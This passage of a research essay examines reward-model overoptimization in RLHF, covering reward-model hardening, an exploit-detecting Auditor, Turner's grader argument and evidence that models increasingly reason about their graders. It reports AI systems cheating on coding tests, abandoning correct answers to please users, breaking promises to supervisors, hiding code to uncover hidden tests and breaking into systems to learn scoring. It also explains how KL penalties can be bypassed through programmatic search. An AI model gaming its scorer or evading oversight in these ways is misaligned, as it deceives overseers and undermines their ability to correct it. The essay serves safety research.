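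Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that ordinary training with human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model, because developers keep collecting human judgments on the current policy's outputs and updating the reward model with them. If the policy starts adding needless apologies, for example, people mark those responses down and the next reward model penalizes them. The reward model therefore only has to be roughly right about the current policy's outputs until the next update. A fragile reward model needs more frequent updates and so more labels. Greenblatt called this a problem of sample efficiency, and he expected it to shrink because larger models seemed to learn more from each label. He accepted, though, that the people giving feedback must not be fooled.

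Gleave partly agreed, but thought the number of labels needed could be enormous. Suppose a reward model overrates 20 habits, and a policy can combine them freely. Twenty corrections are enough if each one teaches the reward model about a habit wherever it appears, but people need about a million if they have to correct each combination separately. Gleave described the two cases as linear and exponential growth, and said that in the exponential case developers might as well drop the reward model and let people score the policy directly. He added that researchers have trained models on adversarial inputs for years without making them safe from attack, and he saw no reason for chatbot training, which does this by accident, to work better.

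The formula by Aouad and colleagues, described earlier, shows how much updating the reward model can help. A reward model trained once on M comparisons supports a KL budget of roughly log M, so the comparisons needed grow exponentially with the KL divergence. If scores are normally distributed, a gain of six standard deviations has a KL divergence of 18 nats and would need about e¹⁸, or 66 million, comparisons. If the developers update the reward model halfway, using outputs from the improved policy, each half gains three standard deviations, has a KL divergence of 4.5 nats, and needs about 90 comparisons.

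These numbers leave out constants, so only the contrast between them is meaningful. The calculation also assumes that the policy's outputs vary as much after the first half as before it, though real policies' outputs often become more uniform. Still, it supports Greenblatt's main point that a reward model is much easier to keep accurate near the current policy than far from it. It doesn't address Gleave's worry that the reward model might learn too little from each correction.

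### Whether a brief mistake matters

Gleave's other objection was that corrections come after the policy has earned reward for bad behavior. By then, training may have strengthened some part of the network that works against the developers' aims. Once people notice and penalize the behavior, further training might remove that part, or it might only make it better at fooling them. Asked which of several concerns was central, he chose this kind of harm over the cost of labels.

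Greenblatt thought a policy that exploits its reward model would probably be somewhat less useful rather than dangerous. He also expected such failures to show up early, since they don't require a clever model, and companies would then have commercial reasons to fix them.

Gleave expected the trouble to come later, when models are trained to do much better than the best human examples. That would take far more steps than training a chatbot, which mostly brings out abilities the starting policy already has, and he doubted that people could label outputs fast enough to keep up. Greenblatt answered that developers already collect labels during training to prevent exploits. Gleave replied that they find it a nuisance and seem to do as little of it as possible. Neither gave figures for how often companies update their reward models.

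They also disagreed about Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy without a separate reward model. Greenblatt thought it should remove the problem entirely. Gleave suspected the problem would remain but be harder to see, because the method's formula comes from the same objective with a KL penalty. The 2024 study of such methods supports Gleave, since it found overoptimization in them too.

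### Rolling the policy back

By the end they agreed that a reward model doesn't have to be accurate on every input, and that fresh labels and the KL penalty both make training more tolerant of the model's errors. They also thought a long run against a fixed reward model, without a strong KL penalty, would probably fail.

In a later exchange, Gleave mostly accepted that standard training with human feedback has a sample efficiency problem. At worst, he wrote, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and be useless but probably not dangerous. He no longer treated lasting effects on the policy as central to his view. He still thought that the labels could cost far too much, and that some tasks might need many more than others. His strongest remaining concern was tasks too complex for people to judge, where nobody can correct the reward model.

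During the first exchange, Gleave suggested a way to avoid rewarding bad behavior at all. Developers train the policy for a while and have people label its outputs. They update the reward model, reset the policy to its state before that training, and train it again. They can repeat this until people approve of the result. The policy that continues then retains nothing from the exploits that people caught.

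Gleave expected rolling back the policy to be much less sample efficient than ordinary training, and he proposed using the number of extra samples needed to measure how much the reward model's fragility matters. Greenblatt asked what safety rolling back would add and doubted that it would be important. The essay gives two further arguments for rolling back. The reward model only has to prevent the same exploit from working repeatedly, and if the policy turns out very differently under the updated reward model, developers have a warning that the earlier version was flawed.

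### Two rounds of retraining

Bukharin and colleagues retrained the reward model in a way close to this proposal, except that a program supplied the labels. They trained the flaw-seeking policy described earlier and kept its responses that the target reward model scored above average for the prompt, but on which two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each of these, as the rejected response, with an above-average response from the starting policy as the preferred one. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked that model in the same way. They used the flaw-seeking policies only to produce training data and started the final policy fresh.

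After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Ordinary policies trained against the hardened reward model stayed above their starting quality for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one (three times, according to the paper's introduction). In the experiment where a large reward model stood in for human judgment, peak quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that training could run longer before it went wrong.

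The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training, and needed no new human labels. By Gleave's proposed measure, fragility therefore tripled the compute needed in this experiment.

Policies did best when Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 attack examples, and worse when they added more. They suggest that the examples were too similar to one another, so the reward model overfitted to them. This result looks more like Gleave's pessimistic case, in which each correction fixes the reward model on only a small set of inputs, although two rounds were enough to stop this attack.

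Automatic labeling also works only for extreme failures. It can't label mild ones, such as excessive formatting, which ordinary training tends to produce. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the gap between the two reward models' scores had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). On responses from the flaw-seeking policy, a larger gap usually meant lower quality (−0.70).

A different attack might also still succeed after the two rounds that stopped this one, just as Wang and colleagues found that a retrained attacker could beat the hardened KataGo. The reward-model attackers restarted against each hardened model, so they had a chance to find something new, but they always used the same method, which needs two reward models to disagree.

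### New attacks on hardened reward models

Tamber and colleagues tested hardened reward models against attacks that the hardening had not targeted. The table gives the share of worse responses whose scores the attacker raised above that of the better response, for versions of their 3-billion-parameter model hardened in different ways. The last row shows the version hardened with the mixed training described earlier.

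| Hardened against | Random typos | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Typos | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% |
| All combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

Training against one attack helped somewhat against the others, but none of the training stopped attacks that swapped in plausible words, and none of it had included such swaps. These swaps are also the edits closest to what a fluent policy might write.

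The hardened models did slow every attack. Against the combined model, the plausible-word attack needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49, or about 21,000 scored texts instead of 12,000. The gradient-guided attack went from 94 steps to 272, counting each failed attempt as 512 steps, the limit. The researchers chose a large budget and found that a smaller one made the models look more robust than they were. But the smaller budget may be a more realistic test for predicting what a policy will do. A training run samples only a few responses per prompt at a time, so an exploit that takes twice as long to find may not appear before the run ends.

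This may explain why hardening still helped policies in the training runs described earlier. The most strongly hardened model produced the least drift from the starting policy. But the ordinary reward model also did well. With the lighter KL penalty, a separate judge preferred the policy trained with it on 55.5 percent of prompts and the untrained starting model on 39.2 percent. For the moderately hardened model, the figures were 57.5 and 38.4 percent. None of these runs had collapsed, so the experiment shows what hardening does when exploitation is mild. In that range, a fragile reward model made the policy slightly worse, much as Greenblatt would expect.

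### A detector that cuts the reward

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a second network to detect responses that exploit it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this network the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response deserves its score. It is trained against a policy called the Hacker, which receives more reward when the reward model scores its responses highly and when the Auditor classifies them as genuine.

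To train the Auditor, the researchers need examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. They rate each one by

S = (1 − C) · G.

G is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's, inside the reward model, matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so that G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is 0.2 and the Hacker's response resembles a better version of the preferred one. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8 and the response is probably an exploit.

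The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward R · A^γ, where A is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine and γ, usually 2 or 3, sets how sharply a low A reduces the reward. With γ at 2, a response with A at 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward and one with A at 0.21 keeps about 4 percent. The rule works only when R is positive, because shrinking a negative R would raise it.

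They tested this on three known exploits, in which the policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, writes overlong responses, or passes coding tests by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| | Abandons correct answers | Average length in tokens | Cheats on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
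| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward model retrained by Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward cut by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Both kinds of retraining reduced the exploits more than the KL penalty did, and the Auditor reduced them most. The Auditor also kept nearly all of the helpfulness gained in ordinary training (78.6 against 79.2), while the KL penalty lowered it to 70.1. But the policy trained with the Auditor still cheated on coding tests almost five times as often as the starting policy.

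Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy eventually gets around, while the Auditor keeps checking responses throughout training. But the Auditor is frozen during that training, so it is a one-time fix too. A simpler explanation is that the Auditor intervenes more strongly, cutting the reward for exploits to 5 to 7 percent of its original value on average, whereas retraining on pairs only teaches the reward model to rank exploits lower. They expect a frozen Auditor to hold up because the Hacker, which was trying to evade it, put it under more pressure than an ordinary policy would. This is plausible, but a much longer run could still find responses that both networks accept.

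The Auditor's success shows that a reward model can contain information about an exploit that its score doesn't reflect. On 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all highly scored, the reward model averaged 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor averaged 0.89 on the genuine responses and 0.21 on the exploitative ones. GPT-4, which read only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

The paper's accuracy figures are harder to reconcile. It reports error rates of 4 to 9 percent for the Auditor, but also an average AUC of 0.82, where AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit. Such low error rates would imply a higher AUC on the same responses, so the two figures probably come from different test sets, with the Auditor doing worse on the one used for the AUC.

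### Do exploits spread to other tasks?

The same study has some evidence that learning one exploit changes a policy's behavior elsewhere. After Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker only to cheat on coding tests, it abandoned correct answers under pressure 58.7 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 percent for the starting policy. A Hacker trained only to abandon correct answers cheated on 28.3 percent of coding tests, up from 4.2 percent. They also cite work from 2025 in which models that had learned to exploit a reward later behaved well when monitored but pursued other aims when unobserved.

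These results count against Greenblatt's guess that learning an exploit has little effect on the rest of a model's behavior. They are less informative about Gleave's original worry that the effects would last. The Hackers were still exploiting their reward when the researchers measured them, and each had also practiced evading a detector, which an ordinary policy does not do. Showing a lasting effect would require correcting the reward, training the policy further and measuring the other tasks again.

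An Auditor also gave some protection against exploits it wasn't trained on. One trained on cases of abandoned answers reduced the average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, nearly as much as one trained on length. But it lowered cheating on coding tests only from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while one trained on coding lowered it to 19.6 percent. A correction can therefore cover exploits similar to the one it was meant for, which is better than Gleave's worst case.

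### When a correction would have to arrive

How often developers need to update a reward model depends on the flaw. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, learned score and true performance rose together for a long time before the policy began abandoning correct answers. With overlong responses, true performance peaked early and then declined. Cheating on coding tests appeared soonest and most abruptly, and true performance fell below the starting policy's. Updates frequent enough to catch the policy abandoning correct answers could therefore come too late to catch it cheating on coding tests.

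Once an exploit has become common, people should need only a few labels to notice it. Exploits made up 303 of the 305 highest-scoring responses that the researchers analyzed in the coding task, 109 of 119 in the length task, and 74 of 106 in the task with disagreeing users. If a real run had similar rates, five randomly chosen top-scoring responses would include at least one exploit more than 99 percent of the time, even at the lowest of these rates.

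Labelers would still have to recognize the exploit. Cheating on a test is visible to anyone who reads the code, but a response that wrongly agrees with a user can look good to a labeler who shares the user's mistake. The reward model in that task learned from human preferences, and some of its bias toward agreement may have come from the people who gave them. If so, more labels from the same people would strengthen the flaw.

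## Do more capable policies reach more of the flaws?

More capable policies probably reach more of the flaws, but there is little evidence that larger policies exploit a reward model more. There is better evidence that, as reinforcement learning goes on, language models think more about how graders score them and act on what they conclude. A policy that does this can reach flaws it would almost never sample by chance.

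A policy can find an exploit by chance during sampling, without representing the scorer at all. But a policy that reasons before answering can also work out what the scorer will accept and write that deliberately. Similarly, a Go player learned the ring attack from the trained attacker's games and then used it to beat KataGo.

When a policy deliberately aims for an exploit, the exploit only has to be likely after the policy has thought about the scorer. Suppose a model writes a fake answer once in a million attempts when it just works on the problem, but once in ten when it first asks what the checker can detect. If it asks this in 1 percent of attempts, the fake answer appears about once in 1,000 attempts. In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, an exploit could dominate a 1,000-step run if its starting rate was above one in 2,500, so this one could too.

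The habit of thinking about the scorer can also become more common when no single exploit does. Suppose a run of 512,000 samples covers 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own exploit, and the policy finds that exploit in one of every 1,000 attempts at the task. Most of the exploits turn up once or never, but the run still contains about 500 exploits. If each one began with the same thought about how the answer will be checked, training rewards that thought about 500 times, roughly as often as Lyu and colleagues' exploits had to occur before they registered. The habit grows only if the thought raises the score on average, including the attempts where it doesn't lead to an exploit.

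### Turner's argument about graders

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that the danger depends on the agent's goal. He considered designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's goal is to find the plan with the highest score. If the grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor's goal is a high prediction rather than many diamonds. A plan that produces few diamonds but gets a high prediction then serves that goal as well as a plan that works. A more intelligent actor finds more plans that the grader overrates.

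Turner illustrates this with two schoolchildren. One wants to do whatever their mother would rate as hard work and good behavior, and the other wants to work hard and behave well. At first they act alike. As they get smarter, the child who wants good ratings notices that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates time near the gym more highly. The other child has no reason to look for such quirks.

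Part of the problem is the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect in which choosing the highest-rated of many options also selects for overestimates. Suppose each plan's true value and the grader's error are independent and follow standard normal distributions. The best-rated of 10 plans is then overrated by about 1.1 points on average, and the best-rated of a million by about 3.4. The chosen plan's true value rises just as fast in this example, so a wider search still finds better plans. Turner is concerned about an actor that studies the grader to find its errors, and for that actor the errors are no longer independent noise.

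In Turner's view, training an agent with a grader does not by itself produce such an actor. Rewards make certain behavior more likely, but the policy gradient formula does not require the policy to pursue the reward or even represent it. An agent rewarded for collecting diamonds might come to pursue diamonds. It could still misjudge a plan, but it would not look for plans that fool its own judgment, because those produce fewer diamonds. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

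### The replies

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that any useful AI system has to select strongly among plans, and that this selection can go wrong with slightly mistaken values as well as with a flawed grader. In his example, a child whose mother meant to teach the value of hard work might value difficulty instead, take ever harder courses and get ever worse grades. Turner replied that a person's values are thousands of small influences on decisions, and that someone could lose many of them and still care about school. He argued that only a score that an agent tries to maximize has to be right about every possible plan. Shah was not persuaded, because he thought that if trainers accidentally reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds, the resulting influences will steer a powerful planner toward pictures.

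Shah also asked whether any useful planner can avoid optimizing against an evaluator. Turner had sketched in code an agent that values diamonds. It generates changes to a plan, predicts their consequences and keeps a change that leads to more diamonds. Shah pointed out that this agent also improves its plans against an internal score, which looked like the design Turner had warned about. Turner answered that the two agents would think of different plans, because an agent rewarded in training for diamonds learns to come up with plans about diamonds, while one rewarded for a grader's output learns tricks for raising that output, such as studying how the grader works. Shah agreed that the plans would differ, but said that safety then depends on what training rewarded, which Turner's comparison of the two designs had left out.

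This last exchange matters most for learned objectives, where the reward is the grader's output. By Turner's own account, a policy trained on such an objective could learn tricks for raising the grader's output if training reinforced them early on.

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on AI safety, objected that an AI that doesn't search for the best-scoring plan would lose to one that does. Turner expected the opposite, because an agent that searches all plans must also defend its evaluator against that search. Dai added that people don't maximize a grader, yet they still reason their way into cults and destructive ideologies, and an AI that thinks as much as a whole society might do so too. Turner accepted that people sometimes fall for such ideas but thought they mostly try to avoid them, whereas an agent that maximizes a grader's score would seek out the grader's errors.

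Another commenter argued that training can turn the kind of agent Turner considers safe into the kind Turner fears. An agent trained by simple reinforcement on a game whose payoffs sometimes switch may learn to change its choice after several failures in a row, as would a planner that modeled the game and maximized reward. The agent can learn this even though the training rule contains no model of the game.

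Turner still makes this distinction but now thinks it more likely than in 2022 that models will pursue reward directly. In a comment on OpenAI's 2025 results about models that cheat on tests, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, wrote that the model tries to pass the tests but does not say it wants to pass them in order to raise its reward. The difference matters little for which flaws a policy reaches, because a model that wants to pass the tests by any means has the same reason to look for their errors as one that wants the reward.

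### Do larger policies overoptimize more?

If capability helped policies reach flaws mainly by improving search, larger policies should exploit the same scorer sooner or more severely. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites a contrary earlier result, that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimization curve, to justify running experiments on a policy with only 410 million parameters.

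The newer *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives a more complicated answer. The study trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. At each step, a policy wrote two stories per prompt, a judge with 4 billion parameters picked the better one, and the policy learned from the choice. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on readers' votes for stories on Reddit, stood in for human readers. Runs lasted about 460 steps.

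The researchers used two kinds of small judge, one that gave its verdict directly and one that reasoned first. Against the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the run, but the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and then declined. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak, around step 130, before declining. Against the direct judge, larger policies wrote better stories, as scored by the large judge. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct judges at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories, yet they produced worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

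A larger policy can reach a judge's flaws sooner, but whether it does seems to depend on the judge. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit these flaws sooner, but say their results don't identify the cause. A larger model may just learn more per step and reach the same flaws earlier.

The lack of a decline against the direct judge isn't strong evidence of good behavior either. The large judge also gives direct verdicts and comes from the same model family, so the two may make the same errors. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the policy's best point opened with the same line, which the large judge evidently did not penalize much. A different judge compared stories from policies trained on the two kinds of small judge and chose the story from the direct-judge policy in 42 of 80 cases, about half.

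Judge size matters too. With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, the best result came from a direct judge with 14 billion. If developers enlarge the judge along with the policy, the policy may gain no advantage over the judge.

A more capable policy can also gain less from exploits, because a fake answer gains most where few genuine attempts succeed, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems. A stronger policy than Tiwari and colleagues' could have scored on the competition problems by solving them. This protection lasts only while the tasks stay within the policy's ability, and developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks.

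### Thinking about the grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. As training went on, the model's written reasoning more often mentioned scoring or monitoring that the task did not, on tests of both alignment and ability. In one set of alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although training had included no alignment tasks.

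In a test where the model has an incentive to falsify a log, thoughts about oversight became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model also searched more often for a grading program. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar change, in which the model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions.

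The policy reasoned more about the grader, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that its rate of successful cheating across all the training tasks stayed very low over the same period. At least in those tasks, the policy apparently looked for flaws more often than it found them. Reasoning about the grader is rare in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

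What a model writes about the grader may not drive its behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) tested this by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed a model acting on them.

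Both copies then did a coding task in which the model promises a supervisor to be honest but can finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty therefore made most of the difference, even though those documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. Nobody rewarded the model for keeping or breaking its promise. It changed its behavior because it had new information about the grader, and a policy could start using a flaw it had never sampled for the same reason.

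The same method gave similar results on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers during training. Its behavior changed little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, so it had not simply become more suggestible. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, with an average shift of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A policy that first finds exploits by luck may therefore learn to aim for others.

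On tests built to bring out this behavior, the two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, and their final actions targeted it in 39 to 42 percent. The rates in ordinary work are presumably much lower. The o3 results compare stages of one training run, so they show the effect of more reinforcement learning and don't isolate capability. But Højmark and colleagues expect the trend to continue, because tracking the grader earns reward in many kinds of task.

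Evidence from newer models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal activations represent easily exploited training tasks differently from other tasks, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its training reward fell. This is fairly direct evidence that the representation helped the model score well, though it could have done so partly by helping with honest work.

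One critic of this research argues that most of the bad habits users encounter are closer to reflexes. A coding model may keep overstating its success even when the user has made clear they don't want this, whereas a model that adapted to its judge would stop. The critic also accepts Højmark and colleagues' results. The two views are compatible because a model can carry over fixed habits from training and still reason about the grader on tasks that resemble training.

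### Agents that can run their own search

A policy that can write and run code has a much larger output space than one that only writes text. It can write a program that tries thousands of variations and submits the one that scores highest, so it does not need to be able to write the adversarial input itself. An agent that submits an image file this way can set every pixel, which a generator with a frozen decoder cannot do.

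This weakens the protection that a KL penalty gives. By the earlier formula for the best policy under the penalty, with a weight of 0.1, a policy that typed out Kwa and colleagues' Starling string token by token would need a lead of about 134 points for the string to become as likely as its ordinary answers. Suppose instead that in one of every 10,000 attempts, the starting policy would write a program that searches for such a string. The penalty normally covers the tokens that the policy writes and not what its programs produce, so the search needs a lead of only about 0.9 points. The Starling string outscored ordinary text by around two points. The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, but even a rate of one in a billion would require a lead of only 2.1 points.

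The program would also need scores to guide its search. Tamber and colleagues' attacks needed thousands of scored texts per response, far more feedback than a training run normally gives on one prompt. An agent could get that many only if its programs could query the scorer or a copy of it. A careful developer would not allow this. Without that access, the agent would have to attack another model and hope the result carries over. The phrases that Raina and colleagues found on a small judge did carry over to larger ones, but Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on reward models mostly did not. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also lists the computing power available to the main system as a factor that makes an exploit more likely.

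In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, agents have attacked the way they are scored, but mostly by finding or probing grading programs rather than by computing adversarial inputs for a neural network. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. The independent evaluator METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested in that set-up. In August 2026, METR found that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. An agent would need the same knowledge before it could run a search against a learned scorer.
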